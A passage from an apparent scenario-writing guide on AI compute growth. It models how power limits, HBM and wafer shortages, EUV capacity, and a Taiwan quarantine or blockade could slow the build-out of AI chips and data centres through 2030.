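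Manufacturing is again a bigger obstacle than cost. Gas engines cost $1,700–2,000 per kilowatt, so even with 70% extra they add less than a tenth to the cost of an AI data centre. But orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and the blades need rare alloys and yttrium, which China has placed under export controls. xAI was fast because it could rent existing machines, which are in limited supply.

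**Batteries** store electricity but don't generate any, and most run down within hours. They can carry a site through a short peak, or smooth the power draw of AI servers, which can swing by more than half the rated load within a second. The IEA expects 20–25 GW of batteries in data centres by 2030. Good figures for how much operators have installed are hard to find.

**Flexible demand** has the largest potential but has delivered the least so far. Grid operators plan for the few hours a year when demand peaks. If data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down in those hours, the American grid would have room for 76 GW more, according to Ostrovsky. CFR, drawing on a Duke University study, puts the near-term potential at roughly 100 GW without new power plants or lines. These figures describe spare capacity across whole regions, and a particular site may still need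 a local upgrade. Data centres also gain little from being flexible. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* notes that regulators usually assume a data centre will draw its full power when demand peaks, and charge it for upgrades on that basis.

Most projects for **building abroad** are still only planned. Spencer and Singh put the Middle East's project pipeline at almost 10 GW. The very large sites in that pipeline total about ten times the region's current capacity, so no more than about 1 GW is running there. Southeast Asia has over 6 GW of proposals. Building abroad avoids an American queue, but developers still have to buy turbines and transformers from the same few manufacturers. The IEA notes that data centres have already been targets in conflict zones.

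### The largest training runs

Training one large model takes a great deal of power in one place, or in several places that work together. The biggest runs were using more than 100 MW by 2025. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), the white paper behind the forecast of 4–16 GW for 2030, expected their power demand to grow 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. The upper part of that range comes from dividing the growth in training compute by the growth in two things that reduce power demand:

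growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in length of run)

With typical values this is 4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8. Runs used to lengthen faster, but many now last over 100 days and developers don't want to wait much longer for results. The lower figure, 2.2, is the historical trend.

Training runs of many gigawatts would be hard to power at a single site, since the largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW. Developers can split a run between sites. Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, according to Epoch AI, which has also sketched a 10 GW run over a dozen sites spread across thousands of kilometres. Each site would need a connection of about 800 MW, so the developer would not have to wait for a single 10 GW connection. Epoch AI still expects companies to build sites of several gigawatts first. The size of the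 largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year.

Spreading a training run across several sites lets it use scattered power but doesn't increase the total supply. In a scenario, a limit on the size of single sites therefore affects how soon someone can train the largest model, while a worldwide shortage of power reduces total compute.

### The International Energy Agency's four cases

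The IEA's cases are the best-known official scenarios for data-centre electricity. They cover data centres of all kinds, which used 485 TWh in 2025.

| Case | What it assumes | Demand in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Current momentum, with current financial and physical bottlenecks | 1,200 TWh |
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI; chip and power bottlenecks ease over time | 1,700 TWh |
| High Efficiency | The same demand for AI services as in Base, but more efficient models and hardware | 970 TWh |
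| Headwinds | Slower adoption and weak AI revenue; local constraints and electricity problems delay construction | 700 TWh |

(Approximate figures from the 2025 report *Energy and AI*.)

In its April 2026 update, the IEA kept its Base Case at about 950 TWh in 2030. Demand tripled by 2030 in the 2025 version of Lift-Off, but the agency now thinks shortages of equipment and memory will keep Lift-Off closer to the Base Case in the near term. It sees more room for higher-than-expected demand after 2030, once manufacturers have expanded. Headwinds and High Efficiency are largely unchanged, though they diverge from the Base Case somewhat later.

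Headwinds is the case that includes electricity bottlenecks, and its demand in 2035 is about 40% below the Base Case. Part of that gap comes from weak demand for AI and expensive credit, and the published descriptions don't separate these from the effect of slow grid connections. Using the whole 40% for the electricity branch would therefore overstate the effect of power limits.

The IEA calculates its Base Case from forecasts of how many servers manufacturers will ship, so it is not an independent estimate of how much power utilities can provide. It is also far below the forecasts from AI researchers. In the Base Case, AI-focused data centres use about 465 TWh in 2030, an average of 53 GW. Even if they ran at half their capacity on average, their total capacity would be only 106 GW, compared with the AI Futures Project's provisional 300 GW.

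Much of the disagreement is about chips. The IEA expects shipments of AI chips to grow only 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, and cites analysts who think memory production can support at most 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. If the IEA is right, there may be enough electricity to run all the AI chips that manufacturers can produce.

### Does power delay compute or cap it?

Hardly anyone disputes that the waits are long. The disagreement is over whether companies can keep getting round them as their needs grow.

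Ostrovsky argues that power limits would only delay the growth of AI computing. Electricity costs little compared with chips, so companies that can afford the chips can usually outbid others for power or build their own. American electricity generation has barely grown for decades, but neither has demand, so this is weak evidence that suppliers couldn't expand. Anthropic made a similar argument in July 2025, when it expected American AI to need at least 50 GW by 2028 and thought the government could make this possible without new laws. Companies also have a strong incentive to hurry. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of AI computing earns $10–12 billion a year, so opening a 400 MW site six months early is worth about $2 billion. The record so far also supports Ostrovsky's view, since AI data centres had reached about 30 GW worldwide by the end of 2025 despite years of warnings.

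By contrast, CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling* calls power the main binding constraint on AI progress. That is hard to defend for 2026, when chips are scarcer than power, but it could become true. The best evidence for a cap is that, according to Pandey and colleagues, the large data centres that opened in 2024 and 2025 had secured their power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush. The record up to 2025 therefore mostly shows how well companies did when the grid still had room. Developers who applied later have had a much harder time.

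The popular comparison between growth in data-centre demand and growth in the grid is less convincing evidence of a power limit. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) reports that data-centre demand is growing 19% a year and the grid only 2%. But data centres use under 2% of the world's electricity, so 19% growth adds only about 0.3% to total demand, which a grid growing at 2% could supply several times over. The growth is a problem because it is concentrated in a few places. The IEA expects data centres to account for almost half of the growth in US electricity demand to 2030.

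Delays to individual projects can also cap the growth of the whole industry. Suppose developers apply for 60 GW a year and utilities connect 40 GW. After three years the backlog is 60 GW, and a new applicant waits a year and a half. Each developer experiences a delay, because every project eventually gets its power, but the industry never gets more than 40 GW a year and the wait keeps growing. The industry's growth therefore depends on how many gigawatts suppliers can add each year and how fast that number rises.

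At the scale of 2026, the evidence favours a delay rather than a cap. But the slowing baseline adds 117 million H100e in 2028, which at 0.67 kW each would need 79 GW of new power that year. No workaround has come close to providing that much. On-site gas might provide 27 GW in total by 2030, and flexible demand depends on rules that mostly don't exist yet. If chip production grows as fast as this baseline assumes, a cap in the late 2020s is a serious possibility.

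### A mild and a severe power branch

In the mild branch, power limits delay chips by six months. In the severe branch, the world can add no more than 30 GW of AI data centres a year, about what the chips of 2026 need.

| | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI chips that are waiting for power reach half a year's deliveries | New AI data-centre power stays at or below 30 GW a year while chips sit unused |
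| Start | The delay builds up during 2028 | January 2028 |
| Size | Half of each year's deliveries are not yet running at year's end | 62% of the baseline flow in 2028, about 70% in 2030 |
| Duration | Through 2030 | Through 2030 at least, since large turbines ordered in 2026 arrive around 2031 |
| Who is hit | Developers that depend on crowded American grids; those with older contracts or their own gas plants lose less | Nearly everyone outside China, which has abundant power |

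Both branches start from the 107 million H100e that the slowing baseline reaches at the end of 2027. The severe branch assumes that efficiency improves by 28% a year, so 30 GW supports 45 million new H100e in 2028 and 73 million in 2030.

| End of year | Baseline: stock | New power the baseline needs that year | Mild: running stock | Severe: running stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 224 | 79 GW | 166 | 152 |
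| 2029 | 411 | 98 GW | 318 | 209 |
| 2030 | 654 | 100 GW | 533 | 282 |

(Stocks in millions of H100e.)

The two branches look alike in 2028 and then separate quickly. By the end of 2030, the mild branch is 19% below the baseline and the severe branch is 57% below. The severe branch then has as much compute as the baseline had in about April 2029, so it is 20 months behind, and the gap is still growing. If companies replaced all chips installed before 2026 with chips from 2030, they would gain about 55 million H100e, and the severe branch's shortfall would fall to 48%.

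The severe branch is severe only relative to this baseline. In the IEA's Base Case, manufacturers ship about 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030, or roughly 24 GW with cooling, so a 30 GW ceiling would have no effect. A writer who expects chip production to grow that slowly needs a much lower ceiling to create a power shock. The mild branch is more likely because it requires only that existing delays get somewhat worse. The severe branch requires chip production to grow as fast as AI forecasters expect while the supply of power stops speeding up.

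## Building the chip-supply branch: wafers, memory and packaging

A chip-supply branch can start from the existing shortage of advanced wafers and HBM. The writer has to decide how long the shortage lasts and how much worse it gets.

### Why chips ran short

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, cloud companies began to spend far more on AI, while chipmakers cut investment. TSMC's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, and CNAS found that the big memory makers also invested less in those years than in 2022. During the pandemic shortage, customers had placed duplicate orders to be sure of getting enough chips. Manufacturers had expanded to meet those orders, then lost money in the glut that followed, when much of the demand turned out not to exist.

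New fabs take years to build, so low investment in 2023 and 2024 still limits supply in 2026. TSMC spent $41 billion in 2025, 37% more than the year before, and 张 reports a budget of $60–64 billion for 2026. In January, Wei expected the 2026 spending to add almost nothing to supply that year, a little in 2027, and much more in 2028 and 2029.

Stratechery argues that TSMC's caution is rational because TSMC has to pay for idle factories if it builds too much, while its customers lose most of the revenue if it builds too little. On this view, only serious competition from Samsung or Intel would make TSMC build faster. Samsung has made some progress since then. It expects to more than double its number of 2-nanometre projects in 2026 and has begun installing machines at a fab in Texas, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*. But TSMC has already raised its 2026 budget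 substantially from the $52–56 billion it planned in January, without losing much business to anyone.

HBM also needs far more wafers per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM. Suppose HBM uses 25 of every 100 memory wafers, and its output grows 55% a year while the total number of wafers stays the same. HBM would then need 39 wafers after one year, 60 after two and 93 after three. Switching lines from ordinary memory can therefore sustain fast growth for only about two years before HBM depends on new fabs. Manufacturers used to raise output by fitting more memory onto each wafer, but CNAS notes that those improvements have stalled over the past decade.

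### TSMC's most advanced lines

The 3-nanometre lines are the tightest because they make both Nvidia's newest chip, Vera Rubin, and Google's TPUv7. TSMC normally stops expanding a process once it reaches its target capacity, but it is now adding several 3-nanometre fabs. Fabs in Tainan and Arizona should start production in 2027, and 张 lists another in Tainan for the first half of 2028 and one in Japan for 2028. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre equipment, which is quicker than building new fabs. It expects to more than double its 2-nanometre capacity in 2027, though CNAS reports that customers have booked those lines through 2028.

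Despite this expansion, TSMC now expects relief later than it did in the spring. In April 2026, Wei expected supply to meet demand in 2027. By October, TSMC expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, partly because manufacturing equipment is also scarce (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*).

TSMC's revenue is a poor guide to how many chips it makes. The company forecasts 44% sales growth in 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026), but its total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year. Much of the extra revenue probably comes from higher prices and a shift to more expensive wafers.

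### Memory prices and the economics of HBM

Memory prices have risen very quickly. The contract price of a standard 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, the current type of ordinary DRAM, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to Herbst's *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (2026). The price per gigabit therefore rose from $0.54 to $3.00. The market researcher TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory in mass production, to cost $3–5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

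These prices give manufacturers an incentive to make DDR5 instead of HBM. A gigabit of HBM sells for 1.0 to 1.8 times as much as a gigabit of DDR5 but takes three to four times as much wafer area, so a wafer of HBM brings in about 25–60% of what it would earn as DDR5. The comparison is rough, since it sets a 2027 forecast against a 2026 price and the largest buyers probably pay less than $48. SK Hynix also expects its 2027 HBM prices to narrow the gap in profitability considerably. Still, AI companies can no longer assume that memory makers will favour HBM because it pays better.

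At TrendForce's prices, the 288 GB of HBM in a Vera Rubin chip would cost about $6,900–12,700. AI servers also need a lot of ordinary memory and storage. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory of all kinds will take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total spending rises by half. Their spending on everything else would then change by a factor of

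(1.5 × 0.32) / 0.53 ≈ 0.91

which is a fall of 9%. That is hard to reconcile with fast growth in AI chips, and the estimate may be too high. Even so, it shows why a writer shouldn't treat a rise in capital spending as an equal rise in compute.

### Packaging

Packaging is less scarce than wafers or memory. CNAS cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which described CoWoS packaging in 2026 as "tight but easing". Packaging shortages can still limit individual companies. Analysts reportedly cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because Google couldn't get enough packaging.

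Public estimates of CoWoS capacity more recent than the 65,000–75,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025 are hard to find. Wafer counts are also becoming harder to interpret because packages are getting larger. TSMC now mass-produces packages five times the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once, and it is developing packages nine and fourteen times that area. A wafer would hold only about a third as many of the largest packages as of today's. Each would contain more computing power, so capacity per wafer in H100e would fall much less than the number of packages.

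### When the shortage could end

The memory makers expect the longest shortage. Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030. Samsung expects supply to remain tight in 2028. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese company that buys memory chips and builds them into modules, doesn't expect supply to match demand before late 2028.

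| Company | Expected relief | Source |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Tighter in 2027 than in 2026; much more capacity in 2028–29 | 박; Stratechery |
| SK Hynix | Memory short through 2030 | Nam |
| Samsung | Memory still short in 2028 | 권 |
| Micron | Memory well short of demand "for the foreseeable future" | CNAS |
| Team Group | Balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest | Herbst |
| Counterpoint (market researcher) | Memory prices stabilise around mid-2027 | EconoTimes |

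SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 large customers, usually for five years, which cover more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that, including orders still under negotiation, the company has effectively sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029, and that customers want more than twice what it can supply. Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027 and aims to have 60–70% of its 2030 capacity under long-term contracts. It also warns that the next generations, HBM4E and HBM5, have larger dies and need more manufacturing steps, so each wafer will produce less memory.

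In past memory booms, however, high prices have led every maker to build at once, and prices have collapsed when the new fabs opened together. CNAS notes that such cycles have cut the number of significant producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, cited by Herbst, expects the current wave of fabs to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028 and points out that earlier booms ended when the new supply arrived. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity.

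SK Hynix has an interest in persuading customers to sign long contracts now. Requests for twice its output could also include duplicate orders, as they did after the pandemic, although the deposits required by the agreements make duplicates more expensive. Investors seem unconvinced. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that the company's shares were still more than 50% below their mid-year peak after it announced record profits.

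Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter*, argues that long-term contracts are replacing the old boom-and-bust cycle, at least for now. The company's construction plans support this more strongly than its contracts do. 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*, report that SK Hynix is building the shells of new fabs early but will open their clean rooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires. This makes a glut less likely, but it also means that a finished building may add no memory supply for some time.

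The memory shortage seems likely to ease somewhat in 2028, when most of the new capacity should start producing. It could plausibly last through 2030 if AI demand keeps growing as fast as the memory makers expect. A glut could also end it early. Compute would then rise above this branch's projection if the glut came from new fabs producing more memory than expected, but it would fall if the glut came from AI companies no longer buying.

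### The EUV ceiling

Even with unlimited money, chipmakers can't print more advanced chips than their EUV machines allow. Europe 2031 uses this limit to calculate a ceiling on compute, building on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel. It assumes about 700 machines by 2031, which could make 780–870 GW of AI chips from 2026 onwards if they made nothing else. If AI gets half of their output, the ceiling is 390–430 GW. Europe 2031 forecasts a stock of 373 GW, just below that ceiling.

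**The number of machines**, 700, looks reasonable. If ASML makes about 65 EUV machines in 2026 and 85 a year after that, it will add 490 by the end of 2031, so chipmakers need to have started 2026 with only about 210 to reach 700. They had been buying EUV machines for years, so 700 may be too low.

On that delivery schedule, the EUV machines work for a combined 2,700 years or so between 2026 and 2031, and each makes about 0.3 GW of AI chips a year. Chips also keep getting more efficient. At 28% a year, a gigawatt of chips in 2030 provides 2.7 times as much compute as a gigawatt in 2026, so a fixed limit in gigawatts allows more H100e each year. However, newer processes need more EUV steps per wafer, so each machine processes fewer wafers a year.

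**The share of EUV capacity that goes to AI** matters most. Europe 2031 compares its ceiling for new chips, 780–870 GW, with a total stock that includes about 30 GW installed before 2026. New chips need to supply only about 343 GW, which would take 39–44% of EUV capacity, so the forecast has more room under the ceiling than that comparison shows. The slowing baseline is more demanding. The table spreads the midpoint of the ceiling over the years in proportion to the number of EUV machines.

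| Year | Average number of machines | Ceiling if AI gets half | New power the baseline needs | Share of EUV capacity AI would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 243 | 37 GW | 31 GW | 41% |
| 2027 | 318 | 49 GW | 53 GW | 55% |
| 2028 | 403 | 62 GW | 79 GW | 63% |
| 2029 | 488 | 75 GW | 98 GW | 65% |
| 2030 | 573 | 88 GW | 100 GW | 57% |

AI would need almost two-thirds of the world's EUV capacity by 2029, which is possible. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips and ordinary server processors, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 21% for smartphones. If AI never gets more than half of EUV capacity, the baseline flow falls by 21% in 2028, 23% in 2029 and 11% in 2030. On these figures, limited EUV capacity could noticeably slow growth in the late 2020s but wouldn't stop it.

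### If memory grows more slowly than processors

TrendForce expects HBM shipments, measured in bits, to grow 50–60% in 2027, according to 财联社's *英伟达据称测试降配版Rubin Ultra GPU，HBM短缺下芯片厂商如何破局？* (2026). Suppose the industry makes 10 million AI chips in 2026, each with 288 GB of HBM. If HBM supply grows 55% the next year and processor supply doubles, there will be enough HBM for only 15.5 million of the 20 million processors, and the other 4.5 million can't be used until more memory is available.

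Designers can respond by using less memory per chip. To use every processor, they would have to cut it to

288 GB × 1.55 / 2 ≈ 223 GB

Nvidia is considering cuts of about this size. It originally announced 1 TB of HBM for Rubin Ultra, due in the second half of 2027, but has tested samples with 256 GB and 192 GB, according to 권 (2026) in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*. By September, it was reportedly moving from stacks of 12 memory dies to stacks of eight, according to Wang (2026) in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*. Wang (2026) reports in *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* that Nvidia has also asked for more eight-die stacks for Vera Rubin.

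Using eight dies instead of 12 cuts the number of dies by a third and, with the same dies, reduces capacity from 288 GB to 192 GB. HBM4E's denser dies could recover much of the difference, which would explain the 256 GB sample. But those dies are also larger, so the saving in wafers is less than a third.

The saving can be made only once, but the gap between processors and memory could widen every year. The next table continues the example with the same growth rates.

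| Year | Processors | Finished chips with 288 GB | Finished chips with 192 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2027 | 20 | 15.5 | 20 |
| 2028 | 40 | 24 | 36 |
| 2029 | 80 | 37 | 56 |

(Millions.)

Cutting the memory per chip by a third removes the shortfall in 2027. Memory limits production again in 2028, and by 2029 the industry can finish only 70% of the chips it has processors for.

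How much the extra chips help depends on the work they do. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达Rubin Ultra缩水* summarises SemiAnalysis's argument that memory speed matters more than memory capacity when companies run AI models. HBM speed depends mainly on the number of stacks and their connections, so a chip with shorter stacks can be just as fast. If that holds, 20 million chips with less memory can do 29% more work than 15.5 million with the full amount.

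A very large model might not benefit at all. If it needs 5,760 GB, it fits on 20 chips with 288 GB each or 30 chips with 192 GB each, so a given supply of HBM holds the same number of copies either way. Li (2026) notes in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* that cloud companies may have to reconsider how many chips their large models need. The extra chips also need packaging, networking and power. H100e overstates the gain because it measures only processing speed and ignores the difference in memory between chips.

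The same calculation applies to the slowing baseline, whose flow grows 2.2 times in 2027. If HBM supply grows 1.55 times, each gigabyte has to support 1.42 times as much compute as in 2026. Cutting memory per chip by a third would allow 1.5 times as much, and faster processors would also help. The baseline is therefore achievable in 2027, but with little margin for other problems.

### A mild and a severe chip branch

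In the mild branch, new fabs open on time and the shortage ends in 2029. In the severe branch, HBM supply grows 55% in 2027 and then only 25% a year, about the growth rate SK Hynix expects for all DRAM in 2027. Growth would slow this way if manufacturers ran out of ordinary memory lines to convert to HBM while new fabs opened slowly.

| | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Event | HBM and 3-nanometre wafers remain sold out until new fabs close the gap | HBM shipments grow no more than 25% a year after 2027, and customers still want more |
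| Start | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Size | 20% of the baseline flow in 2027 and 2028 | 30% of the baseline flow in 2027, 65% in 2030 |
| Duration | Two years | Through 2030 |
| Who is hit | Mainly buyers without long-term contracts | Nearly every company that depends on TSMC and the three big memory makers |

The severe branch assumes that compute per gigabyte of HBM doesn't improve. Both branches start from the 45 million H100e that the baseline reaches at the end of 2026.

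| End of year | Baseline: stock | Mild: stock | Severe: stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 107 | 95 | 88 |
| 2028 | 224 | 188 | 143 |
| 2029 | 411 | 375 | 211 |
| 2030 | 654 | 618 | 295 |

(Millions of H100e.)

By the end of 2030, the mild branch is only 5% below the baseline, because deliveries have recovered and the earlier losses are small compared with later deliveries. The severe branch is 55% below. If designers permanently cut memory per chip by a third, the severe branch's shortfall would shrink to about 36%, so a writer should state whether the branch includes such redesigns.

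A severe chip shortage and a severe power shortage together would reduce the stock of AI computing by less than the sum of their separate effects, because fewer chips need less electricity. Either shortage alone cuts the 2030 stock by more than half. With both, memory limits how much computing is added in 2027, and power limits it from 2028. The stock reaches about 264 million H100e in 2030, which is 60% below the baseline and only slightly below the level with the chip shortage alone.

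### Signs to watch

| Sign | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast growth in HBM shipments for 2028 | 50% or more | About 25% |
| TSMC's new 3-nanometre fabs | Open in 2027 and 2028 as planned | Slip by six months or more |
| Memory in new AI chips | One round of cuts, then stable | Further cuts in 2028 |
| Premium for buying memory without a contract | Narrows from the current 30–50% as shipments rise | Stays high into 2028 |
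| SK Hynix's new fabs | Clean rooms open soon after the shells are finished | Shells stay partly empty while customers still want more memory |

Slower price rises don't reliably show that the memory shortage is easing. TrendForce expects contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026, and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast of 15–20% for storage memory. DRAM increases should then shrink to 0–5% a quarter by late 2027. But long-term contracts cap the price of nearly half of all DRAM purchases, according to 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026), so prices can level off while memory remains scarce.

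Reports of falling supply can mislead too. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect the leading manufacturers' supply to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. Yet SK Hynix expects its own DRAM shipments to grow by about 25% in the last three months of 2026. Han's sources are most likely describing what is left for smaller buyers after the cloud companies take their share. Total HBM shipments are a better measure of supply. If they rise while prices fall, new supply is ending the shortage, but if both fall, AI companies are cutting their orders and the scenario needs a demand branch instead.

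## Specifying a Taiwan disruption: quarantine, blockade or invasion

"Taiwan conflict" is too vague to define a scenario branch. It could mean a week of customs inspections that delays some ships but hardly affects compute, or a war that destroys the fabs where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips and cuts the supply of new ones for years.

A quarantine, a blockade and an invasion differ in which parts of chip production and delivery they stop. Taiwan's fabs need electricity, most of which comes from imported fuel. They also need chemicals, staff, and spare parts and engineers from foreign toolmakers. The packaging plants need high-bandwidth memory, much of it from South Korea, and the finished chips need a way off the island. Deliveries end when any one of these fails, so a scenario writer has to specify which fails first and when.

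| Event | Chip exports | Fuel | Chemicals, memory and foreign engineers | When chipmaking stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Continue by air unless China also controls flights | Arrives late | Mostly arrive | Probably never, if the quarantine lasts only weeks |
| Blockade | End at once if China closes the airspace | Stocks run down | Stop if China closes the airspace | Within about nine weeks, possibly much sooner |
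| Invasion, fabs intact but idle | End at once | Matters little at first, because other inputs fail sooner | Stop at once | Within days |
| Invasion, fabs destroyed or disabled | End at once | Matters only after rebuilding | Matter only after rebuilding | At once |

### Quarantine

CSIS defines a quarantine as an operation led by law enforcement to control sea or air traffic, and a blockade as a military campaign to reduce that traffic sharply. In the smaller of its two quarantine scenarios, China announces "enhanced customs inspection rules" with 48 hours' notice. Every cargo ship and tanker bound for Taiwan must file a declaration with Chinese authorities, and the coast guard boards ships that don't comply. The operation focuses on one main port, and China starts to wind it down after about a week. In the larger scenario, ships need China's permission to enter, and the operation lasts more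 than two weeks. China isn't trying to seal off the island in either scenario.

A quarantine of this kind would have little effect on the supply of AI chips because they are light and valuable enough to leave by air. At a generous 2 kg each, a million chips weigh 2,000 tons, or about 50 loads for a C-17, a large American military transport plane. Even if a two-week quarantine stopped all cargo flights in 2028, it would delay only about 4 million H100e, assuming that 85% of the slowing baseline's flow depends on Taiwan. The fabs could keep working and ship the delayed chips afterwards, so the stock at the end of the year would hardly change.

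The hypothetical quarantine of January 2028, which cuts the flow by 85% for six months, is therefore much harsher than either CSIS scenario. China would have to control flights as well as ships, for more than ten times as long. Controlling flights might be easy. *How China could take Taiwan without even needing to invade*, a news story about the CSIS work, reports that Chinese aircraft would need to warn off only a handful of flights to stifle all air traffic. China could also require planes to stop on the mainland for inspection, which US export controls would make very awkward for a plane carrying Nvidia's best chips.

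The legal label is a poor guide to how severe a disruption is. In one set of CSIS wargames, China used only its coast guard, maritime safety agency and militia, and they fired no shots, yet only 13% of the merchant ships got through. This is a quarantine by the definition above, but its effect on fuel supplies is almost that of a total blockade. A branch point should therefore state what share of ships and flights gets through, regardless of who stops the rest.

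### How long Taiwan's power would last

Those wargames come from *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025), the most detailed public study of a blockade. Before running the games, the project calculated what would happen if nothing reached Taiwan. It used the fuel reserves Taiwan reported in 2025, when power stations and industry still had normal deliveries.

| Fuel | Reserve | Week in which it has run out | Electricity after that, compared with normal |
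|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 12 days | 3 | 73% |
| Coal | 45 days | 9 | 24% |
| Oil | 146 days | 21 | 17% |

The large oil reserve helps less than its size suggests, because only about 1% of Taiwan's oil normally goes to electricity. Private generators can burn more of it, but they are inefficient. Gas is the weak point because it is hard to store and needs specialised tankers. Taiwan stores so little gas that even a quarantine could cause a power shortage. If inspections delayed every gas tanker by 12 days, the storage tanks would run dry even though every tanker eventually arrived.

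In Cancian's model, the government protects chip and electronics factories until people's health and safety are at risk. The factories run normally when Taiwan's electricity supply is at 73% of its usual level. At 40%, they get 56% of their usual power, and at 20% they get only 8%, so nearly all production stops. With no imports, that happens in about week 9, when the coal runs out.

The government might not protect the fabs for so long. If the fabs normally use a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, which is roughly TSMC's share alone, they need about 14% of what is left when supply falls to 73%. When supply falls to 24%, they need more than 40%, while homes have power for only half the day. The Taipei Times (2025) describes a tabletop exercise in which China cut off nearly all gas imports and halved the grid's capacity. Taiwan had to choose between civilian services, such as hospitals, and industry,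 including TSMC, as soon as the gas ran short, weeks before the coal would have run out.

Taiwan is also more vulnerable now than in Cancian's main case, which assumed that its last nuclear power station was still running. The station closed in May 2025, removing 6% of generating capacity. In a variant with no nuclear power, less coal, and more gas and renewables, chip production would fall by about half in week 3, and most economic activity would stop in week 7. If Taiwan had instead prepared with two extra weeks of fuel and a rationing plan, these stages would come in weeks 12 and 18. Compared with the main case, preparation delays both stages by about three weeks, but the greener energy mix brings the first forward by about six, so the energy mix affects the timing more.

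Current plans make gas even more important. Taiwan's economics ministry wants to add 25 gas-fired units with a total capacity of 26 GW, largely to supply chipmakers and AI data centres, as Chuang (2026) reports in *Taiwan plans 25 gas-fired units to secure power for 10 years*. If these ran at half their capacity on average, they would burn about 60 million cubic metres a day. Cancian's reserve is 1,000 million cubic metres, or 12 days at about 83 million a day. If the new units came on top of existing demand, the same reserve would last

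1,000 / (83 + 60) ≈ 7 days

Taiwan would have to build a lot of new storage just to keep its 12 days of reserves. Reliable public figures for its reserves in late 2026 are hard to find, so a writer should check them before setting a date for the first power cuts.

### The Gelsinger dispute

In July 2026, Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, warned that completely cutting off Taiwan's energy could damage the world economy more than the Great Depression did. He added that a fab that stops operating usually needs at least 90 days to return to normal, according to 商傳媒's *前英特爾執行長示警台灣能源風險* (2026).

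On 19 July, Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs replied to Pat Gelsinger's warning. It said that the industry had coped with strong earthquakes, the breakdown of global logistics during the pandemic and several international energy crises, and that Taiwan's chip supply chain had never stopped completely (TechNews, *駁 Pat Gelsinger 示警，經濟部：台灣能源及供應鏈韌性高*, 2026).

The ministry's examples are good evidence that Taiwanese fabs recover quickly from short shocks, but weak evidence about Gelsinger's scenario, because ships could still reach Taiwan in all of them. A fab damaged by an earthquake still has power, spare parts and foreign engineers, and in a long blockade it might have none of these. Gelsinger's comparison with the Great Depression is harder to defend, at least for a blockade, because the main economic estimates are much lower. Gelsinger also spent years running one of TSMC's competitors.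 But the warning about fuel agrees with Cancian's calculation, and the ministry's reply doesn't really answer it.

### Blockade

Chipmaking uses little cargo space. Cancian concludes that it could continue during a blockade if fabs get priority for electricity and water, and if planes can carry out the finished chips and bring in the chemicals and gases that fabs need. Some of those chemicals are hazardous, so flying them in would require either waivers for civilian aircraft or military flights.

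Fuel is far too heavy to supply by air. Cancian estimates that an airlift would need 860 flights a day just to keep the population fed and minimally supplied, and electricity might still fall to 20% of its normal level. An airlift could therefore carry chips out of Taiwan but couldn't keep the fabs running.

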